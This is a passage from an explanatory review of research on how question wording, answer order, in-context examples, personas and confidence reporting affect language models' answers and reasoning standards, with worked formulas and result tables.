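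The diagnosis also doesn't explain every effect of wording. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims was at least 73% when users gave their confidence as anything from 0% to 80%, but fell by 18 to 48 points when they said 100%. Being 80% confident of a falsehood is also a mistake, so a model that was grading the user's attitude should have objected there too. Even when a model does answer the wrong question, something in the wording led it to do so. Whether a user writes "think" or "vaguely remember" shouldn't determine whether the model checks the facts, so the model is still unstable in how it interprets the question.

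Some models rarely made the mistake. With "believe", and without any special instruction, Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly on 93% of the false claims and Gemma 3 27B on 97%. Size alone doesn't explain this, because a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion weights scored only 33%, which rose to 96% when it was told not to check facts. Nguyen and Salim tested none of the leading commercial models.

### How a user puts a claim

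A user's phrasing can also affect whether a model accepts what the user says. In *It’s Not What You Say, It’s How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) took facts that a model already knew, contradicted them in 19 ways, and then asked about them. For example, after telling a model that London is the capital of France, they asked whether Paris was the capital and, separately, whether London was. They counted the model as persuaded only if it answered no to Paris and yes to London. They tested 18 models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, none with more than about 30 billion weights.

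Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), emotional appeals and appeals to authority persuaded the models more reliably than other phrasings. Weak claims ("The capital of France might be London") persuaded them less. In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models were harder to persuade than smaller ones, while the Qwen models tended to go along with the user at every size.

Some of this behavior is reasonable. A statement from Wikipedia is better evidence than a bare assertion, and "might be" expresses less confidence than "is". A model that took these differences into account would be applying a standard for testimony. An angry demand to accept the claim is no evidence for it, so a model that gives way to one is responding to something irrelevant. Commands are harder to classify, because "Remember that London is the capital" could be read as an instruction to play along,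 and answering "yes" would then be cooperative. The study ranks the phrasings by how reliably they persuade, so a high rank doesn't show how often a model gave way. Repeated pressure from a user over several turns is a separate matter, which belongs with the weighing of evidence.

### The order of the options

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is a clear example of an irrelevant change, because the wording and meaning of the question and options stay the same. In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka showed that reordering could still change a model's choice, and they suggested that this happens when the model's prediction is uncertain between its leading options. The same year, Zheng and colleagues found that models tend to choose options in certain positions, and they attributed much of this tendency to the letters that label the options.

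Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The question was what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options were heat, light, solar and electrical. With heat listed first, the model chose A, which was correct. They then rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position. The model chose A all four times, so it gave four different answers.

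Their method uses rotations to measure two things. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the order does. The skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters. If a model sticks to one option, such as heat, its answer lands once on each letter over a full set of rotations. Only questions that flip can therefore make some letters more popular than others, and it follows that

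$$\text{unevenness of all answers} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{skew}$$

where unevenness and skew are both standard deviations across the letters.

By this formula, two models can choose each letter equally often but differ in how many of their verdicts are unstable. This matters because people often check for bias by counting letters. Suppose a model chooses A 30% of the time when there are four options. It might flip on 20% of questions and choose A for half of those (0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%), or flip on 10% and choose A for three quarters of them (0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30%). The first model would have twice as many unstable verdicts as the second.

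The order of the answers can affect a model's choices even when it picks each position about equally often. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose between five courses of action, listed in random order, in scenarios about military escalation. The first position received 22.1% of its choices and the second 18.8%, against 20% each if order had no influence. Scenarios in which order made no difference would split their choices evenly across the five positions. Because the second position received only 18.8%, those scenarios can account for at most about 94% of the total (18.8/20). Order must have had some influence in the remaining 6% or more.

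Ok and colleagues measured 41 open models on 12 sets of questions and found that more accurate models flip much less (a rank correlation of −0.95). This is partly arithmetic, since a model that is always right can't flip, but the pattern held even where accuracy didn't limit how often a model could flip. Within each set, flips were most common when the model's two leading options had similar probabilities. If we pick one question that flips and one that doesn't, the one that flips has the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time.

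In many cases, order seems to act as a tie-breaker. Someone who can't decide between two answers and ticks the first may still have standards, but the standards don't settle the question or the person doesn't know enough to apply them. A flip rate doesn't distinguish these cases from the more serious ones, in which a model strongly favours one answer in one order and strongly favours another when the order changes.

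### Letter or position

Moving the text of the options between slots shows whether a model favours a slot regardless of its content, but not whether the� label or the position causes the preference. *PageRecall* (2026), a system for answering questions from scientific papers, chose D for 22 of 50 questions, and D was both the label and the last position in the list. To separate the two, an experimenter also has to change the labels, for instance by listing the options in the order D, C, B, A or by using different symbols. The label is responsible if the preference follows the letter, and the position is responsible if it stays with the last line.

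Experiments disagree on whether a model's preference among answer options follows the label or the position. Zheng and colleagues' explanation implies that the preference should move when the labels change. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) showed three models the options from legal questions without the questions themselves, and found that position mattered more than the label. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) used nonsense questions so that no right answer could hide a preference. Some models followed position, some the label, some the letters that had been correct in the examples they were shown, and some a mixture. When Nowak and colleagues gave every option the same kind of unordered label and asked for the whole answer in words, the variance in accuracy between orderings fell to about a third of what it had been.

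The answer may depend on the model. This matters little for reasoning standards, because neither an option's letter nor its position in the list is a reason to believe it is correct.

### Averaging over orders

A simple correction is to ask the question once in every rotation and average the results for each option. Suppose that an option's score is the sum of how well its content fits the question, *c*, and how much the model likes the slot it occupies, *b*. Over a full set of *K* rotations, each option occupies every slot once, so its average score is

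$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=1}^{K} (c + b_s) = c + \bar b$$

The term *b̄* is the same for every option and can't affect which one comes out on top.

The radiator question shows how the correction works. When heat moved to B, C and D, its probabilities were 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, while the option at A received 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. A simple vote among the four rotations gives each option one vote, because the model's bias towards A was slightly stronger than its consistent preference for the right answer. Averaging the probabilities clearly favours heat, which was ahead in the original order and totals 1.20 over the other three rotations, where no rival totals more than about 0.68.

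Running a full set of rotations multiplies the computation by the number of options, so researchers have looked for methods that need less. One method estimates the model's overall bias toward each letter from a small sample of questions, then divides it out of the model's probabilities on the remaining questions. Another asks each question only twice, in the original order and in reverse, and chooses the option with the highest product of the two probabilities. With four options, reversal swaps A with D and B with C, which cancels a steady bias toward earlier options over later ones but not a bias toward the outer options over the inner ones.

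Ok and colleagues compared the two. Without any correction, moving all the correct answers from one letter to another changed accuracy by up to 16.7 percentage points on average. The two methods reduced this by similar amounts, to 9.6 points when dividing out the letter preference and 8.2 with reversal. But reversal also removed about a third of the flips, while dividing out the preference hardly changed how often the models flipped. Some of the stability gained through reversal was undesirable, because the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8.

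It's also debatable whether this stability belongs to the model. The stable disposition comes from a procedure that queries the model several times and averages the results, so a user who asks once doesn't benefit. Still, averaging only removes a disturbance from judgments the model already makes. It could recover "heat" only because each separate set of probabilities already favoured heat over the options that weren't at A.

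### Larger models and longer reasoning

Most of the models in these experiments are small. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several larger ones on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They put the correct answer at A for every question, then at B, then C, then D, and compared the accuracy of the four runs. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the best and worst runs.

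| Model | English, immediate answer | English, step-by-step reasoning | Chinese, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Asking for reasoning before the answer reduced the difference for most models. This makes sense, because a model that has just written out why a radiator gives off heat only has to find the letter next to "heat". GPT-5.2's result in Chinese is a puzzling exception, since the difference was between 4 and 6 points in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The scoring required an exact match with the correct letter, so a formatting problem might partly explain the result.

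Li and colleagues conclude that "thinking" models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, are nearly immune to position bias. For multiple-choice questions, their evidence comes from two DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek-V4 had little bias left to remove. Their conclusion is also based on average accuracy, which can hide changes on individual questions.

High accuracy can also make bias hard to detect. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), Tamba's July 2026 test of four commercial models found a detectable position bias only when a model answered about 60% to 95% of the questions correctly. Above that range, a model makes too few errors to reveal a pattern. The bias might still appear on harder questions, or on those with no agreed answer. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reports that asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't eliminate position bias and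 recommends changing the order of the options.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The best current models do very well on easy questions but still make occasional mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark published in November, contains 544 questions that most people find simple. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

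Some of this drop would occur by chance even if the question never changed, since four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, all succeed only 89% of the time. Because the stricter score combines repeats with variants, it can't separate chance from the effect of the changes. Faisal also notes that some variants go beyond rewording and have different objects or a different layout, which can make a question harder.

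The questions are also not a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, all from the first half of 2026 or earlier, got it wrong at least once in four tries. A typical easy question would presumably cause fewer failures.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Misreading the colours on a neon sign is a serious fault in a system that has to read signs, but it's only weak evidence about the rules the model uses to form beliefs from what it has read correctly.

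## Giving the model examples or a persona

A user can add examples or a persona to a prompt to show the model what they want. An insurer might show a model two settled claims before asking about Steve's GPS unit, or tell it to answer as a strict claims adjuster. If the verdict then changes, the insurer may have wanted that. The change counts against the model only if it goes beyond what the examples or persona justify.

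### Inferring the task from examples

In-context examples are solved cases placed in the prompt to show the model what to do. They often improve its answers without changing its weights. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suggest that the model uses the examples to infer the task. In their illustration, the prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". Of the many words that could come next, GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

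They think models acquire this ability from ordinary text. Predicting the next word of a biography is easier for a model that can tell it is in a biography, and the same ability lets it work out that a list pairs names with nationalities. On this account, the probability of an answer is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt})\; P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

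Suppose "accessory" has a broad sense (anything people use with a car) and a narrow one (only things fixed to the car), and the model starts out 80% confident that the insurer means the broad one. The prompt then gives two settled claims, in which the insurer counted a roof rack as an accessory but not a phone charger.

| | Broad sense | Narrow sense |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the examples | 0.8 | 0.2 |
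| Chance of "yes" for a roof rack | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance of "no" for a phone charger | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product of the three | 0.072 | 0.162 |
| Probability after the examples | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The roof rack makes no difference because it fits both senses equally well, but the charger makes the narrow sense more likely. If a GPS unit in a removable holder has a 90% chance of a "yes" in the broad sense and 20% in the narrow one, the overall probability of "yes" falls from 76% to 42%. The verdict changes to "no", as it should. A clerk who had seen the same two claims would also have good reason to change their mind.

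If each example is independent evidence about the task, the order of the examples shouldn't matter, because multiplying their probabilities in a different order gives the same product. An order effect is then a sign that something other than task inference is influencing the answer. Real models show order effects, and so did the small models that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text built to match their theory.

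Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the same calculation in logarithms, where evidence adds up instead of multiplying:

$$\log\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(c')} + \log\frac{P(x \mid c)}{P(x \mid c')}$$

Here *c* is one candidate task, *c′* is the alternative and *x* is the set of examples. In the insurance case, the narrow sense starts at −1.39 and the examples add 2.20, for a total of 0.81, which gives a probability of 0.69. Probability is an S-shaped function of this total, so examples have little visible effect when one task is much more probable than the other and a large effect when the two are about equally probable. A gradual change in the task a model infers can therefore cause a sudden change in its answers.

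Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example questions about whether it would say a certain statement, each answered as a persona such as a moral nihilist would. As examples were added, the model's answers changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. A version of the formula predicted the model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. To fit the curves, they had to assume that evidence builds up more slowly than the number of examples. The fit shows that the model's behaviour follows the predicted curve, but it doesn't show that the network carries out this calculation.

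### Order and labels in older models

The order effects in early models were far too large for the inference account to explain. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put four labelled phrases from film reviews in all 24 possible orders and had GPT-2 and GPT-3 models classify new phrases as positive or negative. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. An order that worked for one model often failed for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. The largest GPT-3's accuracy varied little on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, but much more when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones (7.3 points).

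In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found a similar range of accuracy, from 54.3% to 93.4%, in a GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights. They traced much of it to the model's tendency to repeat labels that were common among the examples or came near the end. After three positive examples followed by one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Favoring the more common label can be sensible, since most reviews may be positive if most of the examples are. But there is no reason in this task to give the last example more weight than the first.

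They measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A", which should have made the two labels equally likely. With one pair of examples, the model gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability that label received for "N/A". With two labels, this is the same as raising the probability needed for a "Positive" answer from 50% to 61.8%.

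For another prompt, a threshold of 68% would have given 94% accuracy. The model could still almost always tell good reviews from bad ones, but the examples had made it too likely to answer "Positive". This is closer to a change of standard than the tie-breaking that seems to explain many flips in multiple-choice tests, because it affects how much evidence the model needs to choose one answer over the other. It isn't the whole explanation, though, because when Lu and colleagues applied the correction, accuracy rose but still varied a great deal between orders of the examples.

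Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that wrong labels in the examples did surprisingly little harm. They tested 12 models on up to 26 datasets, and replacing the labels with random ones from the same task generally lowered performance by no more than 5 points. When the models were queried in the usual way, using random English words as labels instead lowered it by 5 to 16 points. In most setups, replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences also lowered performance more than randomizing the labels did.

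This makes sense if the examples mainly help the model recognise a task it already knows. Randomly labelled reviews still look like a sentiment test and don't suggest any other task. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a study of what models recover from examples, describes earlier work that distinguishes recognising a familiar task from learning a new pairing of inputs and labels.

Systematically flipped labels point to a different task, in which "negative" means positive. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that larger models were better at following such labels, though the GPT-3 models' accuracy against the original labels fell only to the level of guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models to follow instructions had weakened the ability to follow flipped labels, and that training them on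 arbitrary labels restored it.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B classified over 90% of film reviews correctly without examples. After eight flipped examples, it gave the correct answer about 48% of the time and the flipped answer otherwise. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn the reversed meaning from a prompt. But the prompt still told the model to classify the sentiment of each review, so the examples contradicted the instruction, and a person might well waver between the two tasks. Eight examples may also be too few, since Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128 to trace the full curve in the same model.

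### Examples in current models

The swings in average accuracy are now much smaller. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5, on classification, exam questions and mathematics. For each task, they tried ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. Reordering a set produced a standard deviation in accuracy of about 2 percentage points on average, and choosing a different set produced a slightly larger one (2.3 points).

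Li and colleagues rightly stress that the order of examples matters almost as much as the choice of examples, but neither has much effect on average accuracy. Individual answers may still have changed. GPT-5 nano was no steadier than the open models (2.3 points for order), and they didn't test full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model.

Strong models may also depend less on examples. According to *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), worked solutions to mathematics problems no longer improve the reasoning of recent strong models. These models tend to ignore the content of the solutions, which mostly show them how to format their answers. This fits the inference account, since an example adds little if the question alone makes the task clear.

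### Reasoning in character

A persona instruction tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person or character. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tested personas such as a religious person, an Asian person and a lifelong Democrat on 24 datasets covering mathematics, law, medicine and other subjects. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average when it answered as a physically disabled person than when it answered as an able-bodied person. When asked directly, the same model denied that disability affects mathematical ability.

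In 58% of the disabled persona's errors, the model refused to answer and cited some supposed limitation. In the rest, it reasoned badly. Telling it not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect. GPT-4 Turbo did better, but its performance dropped on at least one dataset for 42% of the personas.

One of the three versions of the instructions told the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". The model was therefore following an instruction to portray someone's abilities, and its picture of those abilities was false and insulting. Its standard for judging a proof or a diagnosis may not have changed.

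More recent studies find smaller effects in stronger models. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports that personas affected scores on reasoning tests most in models with 7 billion weights, and that the effect was close to noise at 14 billion. Personas still affected scores on instruction-following tests at every size. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), ten personas changed the accuracy of frontier models by at most 0.8 points, while Llama 3.1 8B gained between 8 and 13 points with every persona. Since the gain hardly depended on which persona was used, it probably came from having a persona instruction at all rather than from the model adopting the persona's way of thinking.

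Some persona effects just interfere with a model's performance, even when the persona is flattering. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested six models and found that telling them they were experts lowered their accuracy on the MMLU exam questions and their coding scores, but improved their writing and their ability to extract information from a text. One possible explanation in the paper is that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. Faithful portrayal can't explain the lower scores, because an expert shouldn't know less than a non-expert. There is also no reason to think the models had adopted a new standard.

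### Where a persona alters the answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, examined the internal activity of small models to see how a single persona word affects an answer. They told Llama 3.2 1B to answer exam questions as a "good student", a "bad student", an "Asian student" and so on, then chose questions that it got right under one persona and wrong under another. They copied internal activity from the first run into the second, much as Liu and Chu did with hidden states, but one component at a time.

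A layer in these models has two main parts. Attention moves information between words, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each word's list of numbers separately. Copying activity raised the score of the right answer most in the MLPs of the early layers and the attention of the middle layers. In the first MLP, copying only the activity at the persona word worked almost as well as copying it at every word. Poonia and Jain infer that the early MLPs build a richer representation of the persona word, which attention in the middle layers then passes on to the rest of the computation.

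The effect they were tracing was tiny on average, with negative personas such as the bad student lowering the probability of the right answer by about a quarter of a percentage point compared with positive ones. The experiment also can't show what the middle layers do with the information. They could be lowering the model's standard for a good answer, or computing which answer a bad student would give.

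### Steady answers or faithful role-play

A model that ignores its persona will give steady answers but won't be much good at acting. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, studied this trade-off in models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that rewards answers a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. They measured steadiness as follows:

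$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{accuracy under the worst persona}}{\text{accuracy under the best persona}}$$

Models trained in this way were more stable than others but seemed worse at playing a role. When another model judged which of two models better played a kindergartener doing mathematics, it chose Llama 3.1 8B in 50% of cases and Qwen3 32B, which had received this training, in 33%. The rest were ties.

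Oh and colleagues explain the trade-off with a simplified model of training, in which a persona affects only the style of the response, and some styles lead to the right answer more often than others. Training multiplies the probability of each style by

$$1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\,\mu$$

and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Here *μ* is the chance of a right answer in that style, and *β* is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model.

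Suppose a persona makes a childlike style and a careful style equally likely, and the model is right 20% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. If *e*<sup>1/*β*</sup> is 11, training that rewards only right answers multiplies the weights of the two styles by 3 and 9, so the childlike style falls from 50% to 25% of responses. Accuracy also rises within each style, to 73% and 98%. If one persona always used the childlike style and another always used the careful one, stability would rise from 0.25 to 0.75. The training thus makes the model both more stable and less childlike.

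Their remedy is to add randomly chosen personas to the training prompts while still rewarding only right answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on grade-school mathematics, then tested it on harder problems with 16 personas not used in training. They separately scored how well it stayed in character.

| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Stability | Staying in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
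| Original model | 28.6% | 46.0% | 0.619 | 3.19 |
| Rewards for right answers | 34.0% | 49.6% | 0.675 | 3.06 |
| The same, with personas added | 41.0% | 48.6% | 0.818 | 3.41 |

(The accuracies are averages over five runs, and the reported stability scores are slightly lower than the ratios between them.)

A realistic kindergartener would fail nearly all of these problems. The third version of the model has learned to keep a character's voice without the character's ignorance. Most users would want that from a maths tutor but not from a novelist's assistant. The result comes from one small model, and the differences in acting are modest. Still, it shows that a model can get better at imitating a persona's voice while its reasoning becomes less like the persona's, so a change in tone is poor evidence that its reasoning standards have changed.

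### Personality and motivated reasoning

A persona can specify how someone weighs evidence as well as what they know. In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) asked people and models how far a premise supports a conclusion. The six possible answers ranged from "absolutely must be false" to "absolutely must be true", with separate options for conflicting reasons and for no reasons either way. Prompts that gave the models different personality traits, such as openness or neuroticism, changed their answers. A weighted mixture of these answers matched the spread of human answers better than the answers the models gave when the prompt assigned no personality.

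These are judgments about how strongly one claim supports another, so the result bears more directly on reasoning standards than a drop in exam scores does. But Nighojkar and colleagues fitted the weights to the human answers, so a better match shows that the personality prompts produced a useful variety of responses, not that a model told to be neurotic reasons as neurotic people do.

Without a persona, models don't seem to share the well-known human bias of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion that one wants to reach. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political studies by giving the same material and questions to ten models without a persona, which it calls "base" models. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's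 view of an energy law. Across the conditions of each study, no model's average opinions correlated strongly with people's, although three of the correlations were moderate and statistically significant.

This is only weak evidence that the models had a steady standard. The models had no party to defend, so there was little to motivate their reasoning. A low correlation with people also doesn't mean that a model's opinions stayed the same, because they could have shifted in other ways. Many comparisons are missing because models gave too few usable answers. Pate and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which giving models a persona did lead to something like motivated reasoning.

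### A new standard or a portrayal of one

These results could mean that a persona changes the standard the model uses to form its judgments. They could also mean that the model keeps the same standard but applies it to a different question, which is what the character would say. An actor who plays a gullible man doesn't become gullible, and needs good judgment to work out what such a man would believe. In the second case, the model switches questions much as Gemma did when it checked whether a claim was true instead of whether the user believed it, except that here the user asked for the switch.

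Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, provide the best evidence for the second reading. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and tested it on false claims that people believed at the time, for example that light travels through an invisible "aether". To see whether the model itself treated these claims as true, they used a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones based on the model's internal activity.

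When a prompt assigned the role, the model always took on the character's identity, but the probe's readings changed little. Training it on 300 in-character answers had the same result, raising the scores of the period beliefs by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones.

The model also gave up the beliefs easily. After the training, researchers had it assert a period belief, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. It stood by the belief 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were both believed then and true now. It often stayed in character while backing down.

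The second interpretation doesn't hold for every way of creating a persona. A model trained more thoroughly, first on a written description of the character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself, defended the period beliefs 62% of the time and used them in further reasoning 70% of the time, compared with 35% after the lighter training. The probe reading rose by 0.12. The model also became more likely to deny modern facts, and the probe rated those facts as less true.

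This evidence has two gaps. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that probes may detect how plausible or familiar a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. More importantly, they tested the model's beliefs, whereas a standard is a rule for forming beliefs. GPT-3 could tell positive film reviews from negative ones, but its threshold for calling a review positive shifted with the examples. A persona could similarly change how much evidence a model requires for new claims without changing its view of the aether.

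A better test would use claims that the model has no prior opinion about. An experimenter could invent a series of insurance claims with increasingly strong evidence and ask the model to judge them, first as a suspicious adjuster and then as a trusting one. Both readings predict that the suspicious adjuster will require more evidence, so that result alone would not show which reading is correct.

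The experimenter could then ask the model, without a persona, to predict each adjuster's verdicts. If the predictions matched the verdicts it gave in character, the model could be drawing on the same picture of each adjuster in both cases, as the portrayal reading suggests. A match wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that really adopted a new standard might also be able to predict its effects.

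Judgments that aren't part of the performance would settle whether the persona has changed the model's standard. While still playing the suspicious adjuster, the model could be asked to estimate, for the insurer's accounts, how many of the claims are genuine. This estimate should be lower than the one it gives without a persona if its standard has changed, and the two should match if it is only acting. A probe could check whether the change extends beyond the model's answers to how strongly it takes the evidence to support each claim. It is a separate question whether the adjuster, as opposed to the model, might count as having a standard.

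The portrayal would also have to be stable. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* that five open models portrayed people from the same demographic group differently depending on how the prompt introduced them. Interview-style prompts and names such as "Ms. Garcia" produced less stereotyped self-descriptions, and survey answers closer to those of real people, than explicit labels such as "a Hispanic woman". A name is weaker evidence of someone's background than a label, which may justify some of the difference. But presenting the same facts in an interview instead of an instruction gives the model no reason to portray a different person. If that change made the suspicious adjuster more trusting, the role-play reading would explain why the model was answering as someone else, but not why its portrayal of that person had changed.

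## Changes in stated confidence

A model can give the same answer under every wording of a question while its stated confidence changes. Suppose an insurer pays a claim automatically when the model's stated confidence that the policy covers it is at least 80%, and sends all other claims to a clerk. If one wording produces "85%" and another "75%", the wording determines whether a clerk reviews the claim, even though the model's answer is "yes" both times.

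Whether a change in stated confidence counts against a model's standards depends on whether the model's credence (its degree of belief, usually expressed as a probability between 0 and 1) changed too. The model may have reported the same credence differently, as a person might say "fairly sure" to a friend and write "90%" on a form.

### Three ways to read confidence

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three methods that researchers use to estimate a model's confidence. They can ask the model how confident it is, which gives its stated confidence. They can put the same question to it many times and count how often the answers agree. They can also look up the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "yes" or "true" as it begins to answer.

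If a model answers in one word at a temperature of 1, agreement and word probability will match over many trials, because the program draws words according to those probabilities. They can differ a lot when the model reasons first. Suppose it writes a paragraph about Steve's GPS unit before each verdict, arguing for "yes" in seven of ten runs and for "no" in three. In a run that ends in "yes", its confidence might be 70% by agreement, 99% by word probability, because the paragraph has already argued for "yes", and 90% by its own report. Pawitan and Holmes (2025) make the related point in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* that the earlier words may fully justify a very high probability for the last one, and that it isn't obvious how to account for those earlier words' own probabilities.

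In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) asked a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model which element has the symbol Ti. The model gave the words of its answer an average probability of about 0.99 and stated 100% confidence. But when they showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false, it gave "True" a probability of only 0.08.

### Calibration

Researchers usually judge confidence by its calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims to which it assigns 80% are true. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

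$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. A score of 0 is perfect.

Calibration is an average over many claims, so a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence in a particular claim depends on the wording.

| Claims | Number true | Confidence, wording A | Confidence, wording B |
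|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 15 | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 15 | 60% | 90% |
| 80 | 45 | 60% | 60% |

Under each wording, the model states 90% confidence in 100 claims, of which 90 are true. It states 60% confidence in another 100, of which 60 are true. Its calibration error is therefore 0 under both wordings. But changing the wording shifts its confidence in 40 of the 200 claims by 30 percentage points, so an insurer with a threshold of 80% would treat those 40 claims differently depending on the wording.

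### Rewording the request

Xia and colleagues propose three tests of whether a model's confidence changes when it should. Confidence should stay the same when a change to the prompt doesn't affect its meaning, which they call robustness. It should also stay the same when the same answer is worded differently. When the model gives a different answer to the same question, its confidence should usually change, which they call sensitivity.

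Rewording a prompt can change the answer as well as the confidence, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that most studies of prompt changes mix the two. Xia and colleagues therefore compare only the wordings that led to equivalent answers. For each question *i*, they take the standard deviation *σ<sub>i</sub>* of the confidence scores across those wordings, and define

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i$$

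If a model reported 80%, 90%, 90% and 100% confidence for one answer, the standard deviation would be 0.07 and the robustness 0.93. The model in the table above would score 0.97, which sounds excellent, but the score is that high because the model's stated confidence never changes on 160 of its 200 claims.

They compared ten methods on 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, using four sets of factual questions. Some methods used word probabilities, others used probes trained on internal activity, and one used a separate model to predict whether an answer is right. They left out methods based on agreement across samples because their own measures already depend on comparing several responses. The table gives the averages for four methods on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity.

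| Method | Calibration error | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probability of "True" when shown the answer | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence was the most robust of the four measures and by far the worst calibrated. Its sensitivity was also low. When a model gave two conflicting answers, its stated confidence differed by only about 7 percentage points more than it did between two versions of the same answer. Some of its robustness therefore comes from changing little even when the answer changes. The probe at the end of the question scored 0 for sensitivity because its input does not include the answer.

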